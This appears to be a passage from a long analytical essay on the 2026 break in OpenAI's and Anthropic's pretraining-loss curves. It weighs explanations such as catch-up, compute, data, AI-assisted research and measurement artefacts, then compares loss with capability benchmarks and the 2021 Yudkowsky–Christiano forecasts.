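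METR has since put the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio varies widely because the old slope is close to zero. If the new slope is 0.156, an old slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four and an old slope of 0.016 gives about ten. The increase in the yearly fall in loss varies much less, from roughly 0.12 to 0.14.

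In one respect, straight trend lines understate how surprising the break is. When compute and methods improve at a steady pace, reducible loss shrinks by a steady percentage, so the yearly fall in loss should get smaller, but the yearly fall in OpenAI's loss got much larger.

The choice of models matters even more than the choice of line. A trend in the best loss should count only models that set a record, which leaves out o3 and every other model that did worse than GPT-4.5. The record fell from about 0.99 to 0.876 between late 2022 and February 2025, or 0.05 a year, and from 0.876 to 0.761 over the next 21 months, or 0.07 a year. By this measure, OpenAI's progress sped up by only about a third. This comparison makes progress look smoother than it was, because nearly all of the first fall came before GPT-4 and nearly all of the second came after GPT-5.5. But it shows that the sevenfold figure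 depends on a long flat stretch in the middle.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published the equivalent figures for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, including three that Anthropic has not released.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
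| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The numbers only weakly support 机器之心's description of this curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.022 a year using the 9 November date in Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), or by 0.031 a year using the September launch date given by 机器之心. The speed-up is clear only when the unreleased models are included, which brings the rate since April to 0.043 a year, about double the earlier rate.

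However, including them mixes two kinds of date, because a company has a model for some time before releasing it. If Anthropic releases the November model in early 2027, the rate since April, measured by release dates, drops to about 0.03 a year. According to Techkoll, METR similarly thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's had been fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling.

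Anthropic's loss figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models are three times better at prediction, because each company tests on its own text and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's statement that the curves can be compared in shape but not in height. One reason is that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If the total surprise at a word is 1.2, a model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 there, while an equally good model that splits it into three tokens has an average loss of 0.4 per token.

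A difference in units multiplies all of a company's losses by the same number, so it does not affect percentage changes. OpenAI's loss fell by 15.8 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 15.1 per cent between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after GPT-4o, and Fable 5.2. If each company's best unreleased model is used as the end point, the falls are 19.0 per cent for OpenAI and 19.4 per cent for Anthropic. The two companies therefore made almost the same proportional progress in two and a half years, although OpenAI made nearly all of its progress at the end. The match is partly luck, because the two test texts have different and unknown irreducible losses. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a discovery in 2026 took OpenAI far beyond Anthropic.

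### The flat years before the break

If OpenAI ended up about where steadier progress would have taken it, the stall before 2026 needs explaining at least as much as the fall. A rough calculation with the scaling law suggests that it did. Ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by about 14 a year, which cuts reducible loss by about a third at an exponent of 0.154. The irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code is unknown, but it must be below 0.732, because a model has already reached that loss. The table uses three possible values for it.

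| Assumed irreducible loss | Normal fall in a year, from 0.904 | Cut in reducible loss, GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra | Same cut as a gain in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 28% | 9x |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 35% | 17x |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 47% | 62x |

The rate of 0.156 a year that METR found for 2026 is within the normal range in the second column or slightly above it, depending on the assumption. The earlier rate of 0.022 is far below the normal range in every row. Over the two and a half years since GPT-4o, normal progress would have multiplied effective compute by more than 700, but OpenAI's loss fell only as much as a gain of 9x to 62x would explain. These exponents come from other kinds of text, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of software progress could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. But the error would have to be very large to make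 the years before 2026 look normal.

Loss had stalled partly because developers chose to make models cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* explains that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Many developers make small models cheap to run by training them on far more text than the compute-optimal formula recommends. Patel and Han estimate that developers use up to 100 times the recommended amount for models they want to run cheaply during reinforcement learning and for customers. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 100 times the recommended text per parameter has 28 per cent more reducible loss than a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute. Returning to the compute-optimal design would lower loss as much as using about five times the compute, without any new discovery. It is not publicly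 known whether OpenAI moved in that direction in 2026.

The other part may be that OpenAI could not scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. gw proposes this explanation, and some public evidence supports it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw adds that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, which left time for another, bigger training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, but regards it as the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

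GPT-4.5 fits this account. It was larger than GPT-4o, but its loss was only 0.028 lower. With an irreducible loss of 0.5, four times the compute should have lowered the loss by nearly 0.08. Something about the run apparently made it use compute inefficiently, although the two models may differ in too many other ways for a close comparison.

Catching up could also explain the size of the drop. Two years of normal progress would cut reducible loss by 56 per cent, which is enough to explain the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra if the irreducible loss is below about 0.65. With the lowest published scaling exponent, 0.093, that limit falls to about 0.54. The evidence that the catching-up happened is weak, because Brockman's remark is a company's description of its own product and gw devised the explanation to fit the loss curve after seeing it.

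The catch-up explanation can be tested in 2027. A company that has caught up should return to the normal pace, which from a loss of 0.732 would be about 0.08 a year if the irreducible loss is 0.5. OpenAI would then need about five months to reach 0.70 and eight to reach 0.68, the range in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities". At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it would need two and a half months and four months. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, catching up cannot be the whole explanation.

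### More compute

OpenAI has not published the compute behind its 13 points, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates. If the 2026 models were on the line through the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the fall. If they were well below it, better methods or data would explain it. In gw's account, the largest drop, after GPT-5.5, would have come mostly from larger runs on compute that OpenAI had already accumulated.

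Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations each, and many used far fewer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with about 4×10^25 operations. If compute had grown 5x a year from there, a training run in 2026 would have used about 10^27. A Claude model at 10^26 would have used only about 2.6 times as much compute as Llama, enough to cut reducible loss by 14 per cent.

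Mythos Preview accounts for much of the fall in loss between early 2025 and April 2026, and its high price made some observers suspect that it is about five times as large as its predecessor. Kaplan nevertheless attributes the gains mainly to algorithms. He says algorithms have improved so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than the total compute used to train it. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one run. He still considers compute important because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning require it.

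That is strong evidence about one company, but not about OpenAI, whose curve has the real bend and whose spending on single runs may have been quite different.

### Better or better-matched data

Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. That decision would directly affect the loss on OpenAI's chart, because the test text is code. A developer that doubled the share of code in its training data would lower its loss on code even if its models improved at nothing else. OpenAI had commercial reasons to train on more code, since programming had become one of the main uses of its models.

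The test code could also have become easier to predict because programmers at AI companies increasingly have models write their code. If OpenAI's own models wrote part of its test collection, later models trained on similar output would predict it better. The size of this effect depends on how old the collection is.

Neither effect would lower Anthropic's loss on its own text by the same amount, except by coincidence. The similar percentages are therefore weak evidence against a change in the data mix as the main cause. They are even weaker evidence against better data in general, because both companies could have improved their filtering and synthetic text over the same period. Large models can use more text than small ones, so model size and the amount of training text would naturally increase together, and separating their effects would take training runs that only OpenAI can afford.

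### A new architecture or training method

No public source names a single discovery that caused the fall. This is true of Pachocki's post, METR's analysis, Kaplan's article and the outside commentary. Brockman's description of Spud suggests that many results matured together, and Kaplan writes about algorithmic progress in general.

A company that had found a successor to the Transformer would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists. The loss figures are also consistent with such a discovery. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, the whole fall since GPT-4o is equivalent to about a 17x increase in compute. A single idea equivalent to a 10x increase, probably the size of the Transformer's gain in 2017, could then account for most of it.

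Some hints count against a single secret discovery. On 14 February 2026, the month of the break, Altman was still betting that an architecture as good as the Transformer had been was yet to be found. Noam Shazeer did not arrive to lead OpenAI's architecture research until June. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. However, people who already had such a breakthrough might talk in the same way. The comparison with Anthropic is better evidence, because a single secret discovery fits it only if both companies found it or if Anthropic matched its effect with ordinary improvements.

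### AI-assisted research

Many people who see a curve bend in 2026 first think that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The best outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

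METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. His objection is that faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers speed up will buy more research compute as well, and the compute deserves part of the credit. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

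(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive, progress would be 2.1 times as fast with the same compute and four times as fast with four times the compute.

Even the first of these would be a remarkable change, raising software progress from 2.8x a year to about 9x. With compute growing 5x a year, reducible loss would then fall by 44 per cent a year instead of 33 per cent, which is a third faster. This could explain the mild acceleration at Anthropic fairly well, but it is far less than the four- to tenfold speed-up that METR found at OpenAI.

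The timing also makes it harder to attribute the faster fall in loss to AI assistance. Models released in February and March 2026 depend on ideas that researchers tested in 2025, when AI systems were much worse at choosing experiments. Their help would have come too late to explain the start of the bend, though perhaps not too late for GPT-6.2 Astra. And if AI assistance were the main cause, Anthropic should have the sharper bend, because its acceleration is better documented, but its curve is the smoother one.

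*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still active in late 2026, makes a related argument about scores on a capability index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first change, since coding agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that the second was the same event happening later at Anthropic, the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Reinforcement learning cannot explain a fall in pretraining loss, but the faster fall in 2026 also looks like an acceleration of the whole field and turns out to be one company's change of pace.

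### A change in what the test measures

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unlucky choice of sample would not produce a bend by itself, but it could exaggerate one if the sample contained a lot of the kind of code that recent models have learned to write.

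Tokenizers are a more definite concern. OpenAI changed to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the figures do not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and uses fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token of an equally good model. If it needs 5 per cent fewer tokens for the test code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 in the old units, and the chart would not show an improvement of about 0.04 over GPT-4. The fitted loss falls by only about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and the break, so even a small correction of this kind would make the early decline noticeably steeper and the change in slope at the break smaller.

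The earlier switch to longer tokens cannot explain the fall in 2026, which came long after it. A second tokenizer change could explain it only if OpenAI had gone back to much shorter tokens. Splitting the same text into 19 per cent more tokens would lower the loss per token from 0.904 to 0.761 with no real improvement, but a company that wants to serve its models cheaply has little reason to do that.

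Training recipes can also change the loss without changing the finished product much. Kaplan explains that a developer could keep its loss artificially high by altering how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Reversing any of these changes would lower the loss. If OpenAI's cheaper models of 2024 and 2025 finished training in a way that suited later reinforcement learning better than it suited prediction, their losses would make them look weaker than they were.

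An artefact could easily explain part of the difference between the two slopes, but it is unlikely to explain everything. OpenAI's newest models improved greatly in other respects during 2026, and Anthropic's loss reached new lows on a different test.

### What the forecasters of 2021 would have expected

In February 2026, loss on code began to fall faster at a company whose models would soon solve open mathematical problems. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that sharp drops would become more probable as AI grew more dangerous. But the drop lacked the cause he had in mind, an overlooked idea that changes what the technology can do.

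The kink only partly matches the sign Shulman described. It concerns automated programming, the subject he named. But he also required that the kink not come from scaling up inputs, and in gw's account a good part of it did. Most importantly, he required a local discovery with a much bigger impact than the Transformer. No public evidence points to one, and under most assumptions about irreducible loss, the entire fall is equivalent to less than a 100x increase in compute.

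Anthropic's curve is close to what Shulman and Christiano would have predicted for the field, including the slight speedup that both expected once AI began to help with research. But neither gave any reason to expect a curve like OpenAI's, in which one of the best-funded developers made almost no progress on loss for nearly three years and then made all the missing progress in one year. They could fairly answer that they were forecasting the field, where one company's stall matters less if a rival keeps improving.

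For now, the best explanation is a backlog of ordinary improvements and unused compute, which accounts for both the timing and the size of the fall without a large discovery. But this explanation is easier to defend than the others because it fits almost any drop whose cause hasn't been identified.

In 2021, Cotra proposed betting on how many performance trends would break upwards within a few years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the two sides could agree on what counts as a break. In 2026, she helped to analyse a likely example. His doubt looks justified, because METR's fits to OpenAI's figures give a speed-up of four to ten times, while counting only the record lows gives 1.3 times.

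## Whether ability can jump while loss does not

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published measure how well a model predicts existing text. Shulman's sign mentioned "automated programming/Putnam problems", where people mainly care whether a model can solve the problem. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and programming while their pretraining loss hardly moved. Whether that year counts as a sharp change depends on whether Shulman meant a graph of ability or of loss.

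In the strict sense, loss on Putnam problems measures how low a probability a model assigns, on average, to the text of written solutions. Researchers also use "loss" for other kinds of error, which can include the share of Putnam problems a model fails to solve, and Shulman had mentioned "loss on defined benchmarks" earlier that evening. This broader sense fits his purpose better, because he was naming events that would make him fear that powerful AI would arrive abruptly.

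Ability can jump while loss barely falls because most of a written solution is routine. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, and its key idea takes up 20 of them. If a new model's average loss on those 20 tokens falls from 4 to 2 nats and nothing else changes, its average loss on the whole proof falls by only 0.04. But the typical probability it gives each of those 20 tokens rises from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent, which could determine whether it ever finds the idea.

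### How reinforcement learning raises ability

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but often solves hard problems only occasionally. For reinforcement learning, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning before it answers, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version of the method, the developer then adjusts the model's parameters as follows:

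change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average reward on that problem, and the last term is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The update then raises the probability of each success with weight 0.75 and lowers that of each failure with weight 0.25.

After many rounds, solutions that the base model rarely found become common. The model also learns habits such as checking a result or starting again, which matter a great deal in long problems. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 per cent of the time completes all of them 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it completes them 82 per cent of the time.

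None of this can change the published loss, because developers measure it on the base model. Measuring the finished model's loss would not help much, since a model trained to earn rewards may predict ordinary text worse than the base model does.

### Models with the same loss

The clearest evidence comes from comparing models with nearly equal losses on a common scale of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and the model's expected result on the benchmark is

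1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The values are fitted to all the known results, so a model need not have taken every test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks to the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

In December 2026, Kaplan set scores on Anthropic's version beside pretraining losses. The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other.

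| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If OpenAI built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on essentially the same base, as their losses suggest, nearly all of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan was concerned about policy, because a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

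Newer models show smaller mismatches between loss and score. 机器之心 gives scores of 169.9 for Fable 5 and 174.6 for Fable 5.1, whose losses differ by only 0.002. An unreleased Claude model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score, 175.8 compared with 177.4. Differences this small may be noise, or the unreleased model may have had less reinforcement learning.

The ability of OpenAI's models rose faster while their loss was flat than while it fell. From GPT-4o to o3, when loss was flat, the score rose by 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year. Over the next 19 months, loss fell by 0.141 but the score rose by 27 points, or 17 a year, reaching 176.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The comparison is rough because the index's units are arbitrary.

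Pachocki still considers loss the measure to follow, because he thinks other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. According to Faisal, Kaplan says loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. These views are compatible. A better base model may make reinforcement learning more productive, while the amount and quality of that training determine how much of the base model's potential a developer realizes.

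In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much ability improves when loss stays the same. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their base models' losses and their release dates. The fit explains 90 per cent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best score among such models rose.

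Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This weakens the idea that a graph of loss on programming would have looked very different from one of loss on text in general. However, he is unsure that the result holds for the leading closed models. Developers of open models can also train on answers from stronger models, which may raise their models' scores by more than a frontier company could manage alone.

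### Reasoning training as a discovery

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at least on benchmarks that suit it. They compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked the training and estimated how much more pretraining compute the models without it would have needed to match the results. This is a compute-equivalent gain like those for the Transformer, but it is based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

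Kaplan's table gives some support for a gain of about that size. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher than it. With reasoning training but no better base model, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. But GPT-4.5's training seems to have used compute poorly, so beating it is not a demanding test.

The 10x gain is large enough to pass Christiano's 4x test, and it came three years after he said that such a gain would soon be very surprising. But the cost of running the model complicates the verdict. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model with ten times the pretraining compute has about 2.8 times as many parameters, so each token costs about 2.8 times as much to produce. A reasoning model that writes ten times as many tokens per answer would therefore cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the larger model it matches. Customers would pay this extra cost,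 which offsets part of the saving in training.

This also may not have been one discovery. Google researchers showed in early 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Other researchers soon trained models on the models' own successful reasoning, and reinforcement learning is decades old. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was not an example of a surprising jump because it plugged neural networks into existing Go algorithms in almost the most straightforward way. He could make the same argument about o1. Some of the later progress also came from more compute. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much in o3's reinforcement learning as in o1's.

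On the other side, DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that simply rewarding a strong base model for correct answers was enough to make it reason at length, without examples of such reasoning to copy. Reasoning training therefore plausibly counts as an innovation in Christiano's sense, an idea that took little work to find. He had also said that it would generally count in Yudkowsky's favor if "stack more layers" got stuck but a clever idea then had dramatic effects. That description is simplified but fits GPT-4.5 and o1.

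Reasoning training is therefore the best counterexample so far to Christiano's forecast, although it did not cause a sharp drop in pretraining loss. But if Shulman's graphs show unsolved problems, a discovery about as large as the Transformer was enough to change their trend, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that anything much bigger was necessary.

### Breaks in capability trends

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before, with the best-fitting break in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability and that reasoning models were driving the change. According to Epoch AI, the best score has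 risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

The scores behind the first analysis show the shape of the break.

| Period | Models with the best score at each end | Scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 118.6 to 125.8 | 7 |
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 125.8 to 132.3 | 5 |
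| May to December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1 | 132.3 to 142.3 | 18 |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | o1 to Gemini 3 Pro | 142.3 to 154.0 | 13 |

The record looks like it took a small step up in late 2024 and then followed a steeper line. It rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At that rate, o1's gain of 10 points equaled about 1.6 years of progress, but it took just under seven months. By AI Impacts' method, o1 was therefore about one year ahead of the trend, while the first Transformer was nearly two years ahead on WikiText-103. By this measure, reasoning training made the smaller jump, even though both gains are estimated at about 10x.

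The early scores are uncertain, with a range of 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4. The shape of the trend also depends on the scale, since no one knows whether the step from 130 to 140 is the same size as the step from 120 to 130. METR also found an acceleration using a different unit, which is some reassurance, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best.

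Another jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted a line to scores on its own version of the index through Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The line rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months early. Anthropic also tried fitting two lines, one before a break and one after. The second line was 1.86 times as steep as the first if the break came at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as steep if it came at Opus 4.6, but the latter estimate uses very few models after the break. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only a point above the original single line.

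Anthropic attributed the jump to human efforts and gave no details. This is evidence against AI-assisted research as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the jump came from one large idea or many small ones. Mythos Preview's loss was well below that of the Sonnet models of early 2025, so part of the gain in ability probably came from better pretraining, perhaps helped by a larger model, a factor Shulman had excluded. Progress stayed fast afterwards. Anthropic's best released model gained 9.5 points between June and November 2026, compared with about 6 on the earlier trend.

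Sharp changes in loss and ability have come at different times. Ability began rising faster in 2024 with no change in OpenAI's loss. In 2026, Cotra and Denain found the loss falling about seven times as fast, but 机器之心 notes that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index. A large change in either measure is therefore a poor guide to what the other will do at the time.

### Putnam problems and programming

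In 2021 language models were too weak for a graph of Putnam scores to show much. The best result that year on MATH, a set of easier high-school competition problems, was 6.9 per cent. PutnamBench, introduced in 2024, consists of more than 600 past Putnam problems to be solved with proofs that a computer can check. The first systems tested solved a handful. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved about 7 per cent in April 2025, and three months later ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved just over half. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that another of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam. A system from the start-up Axiom then solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 exam, eight of them within the time limit.

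Scores on Putnam problems rose from 7 to 50 per cent in three months, which is a kink by most standards. Percentages exaggerate the rise, though, because the logistic curve in the index formula is steepest in the middle, so steady growth in ability can leave a benchmark score near zero for years and then quickly raise it to near 100 per cent. The systems also differed in how much computation they spent on each problem. The rise still looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture than like a straight line, even if no single discovery explains it. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and proof-checking software all contributed.

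The evidence from programming is more mixed. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, OpenAI reported ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3. These put the models ahead of 11, 89 and 99.8 per cent of human competitors. All three have almost the same pretraining loss, so this is the clearest case of a kink in automated programming that a graph of pretraining loss would not show.

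The kink is smaller if the comparison includes specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field in 2022, and AlphaCode 2 beat about 85 per cent of competitors in late 2023, both by generating huge numbers of candidate programs. Compared with these systems, o1 ranked only slightly higher, though it needed far fewer attempts, and the clear break came with o3.

Progress in everyday software work was less abrupt at o1. On SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, Claude 2 fixed about 2 per cent in 2023. By October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had fixed 49 per cent on a screened version of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 81 per cent a year later. Some of the early gain came from better tools for searching and editing code, and some from the move to the screened version.

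The history of investment in AI programming supports Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano said that one sign of the world Yudkowsky expects would be AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. Instead, companies invested heavily in AI programming long before it could replace programmers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky looked for an event that would suggest the world was as he expected and that could happen without an economic upheaval first. He proposed an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that such a proof would come before world output had sustained growth of 7 per cent a year.

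Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90 per cent. Yudkowsky said it wasn't, and that he was unsure it was even above 50. He was mainly confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world. He put the chance of a proof before then at about 65 per cent if the end was relatively far off and 40 per cent if it was within five years, because fast-moving events would leave people less time to get around to the problem. The next day, Christiano said a proof would not surprise him much, since there was plenty of time for one before growth reached 7 per cent.

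An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026, while world output was still growing at about 3 per cent a year. If the proof counts as automated, this is an outcome Christiano had given a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky's two figures, if taken as his probabilities for the same event, make it 1.2 to 2 times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. Someone who began by thinking the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 55 to 66 per cent chance.

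In a related forecast in early 2022, Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. By his own numbers, Christiano underestimated progress in mathematics on both occasions, and Yudkowsky underestimated it by less.

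But we can't tell from either result how loss behaves. Yudkowsky himself suspected that the Riemann hypothesis might be solved with existing machine-learning techniques while those were still far from AGI. A famous theorem also needs to be proved only once, so steady progress can produce a sudden success. If the chance of a correct proof per attempt rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chance of at least one proof in 10,000 attempts rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent. Lower loss, more reinforcement learning or a single new idea could each raise the chance per attempt a hundredfold, and more computing power could have the same effect on the overall chance by allowing a hundred times as many attempts.
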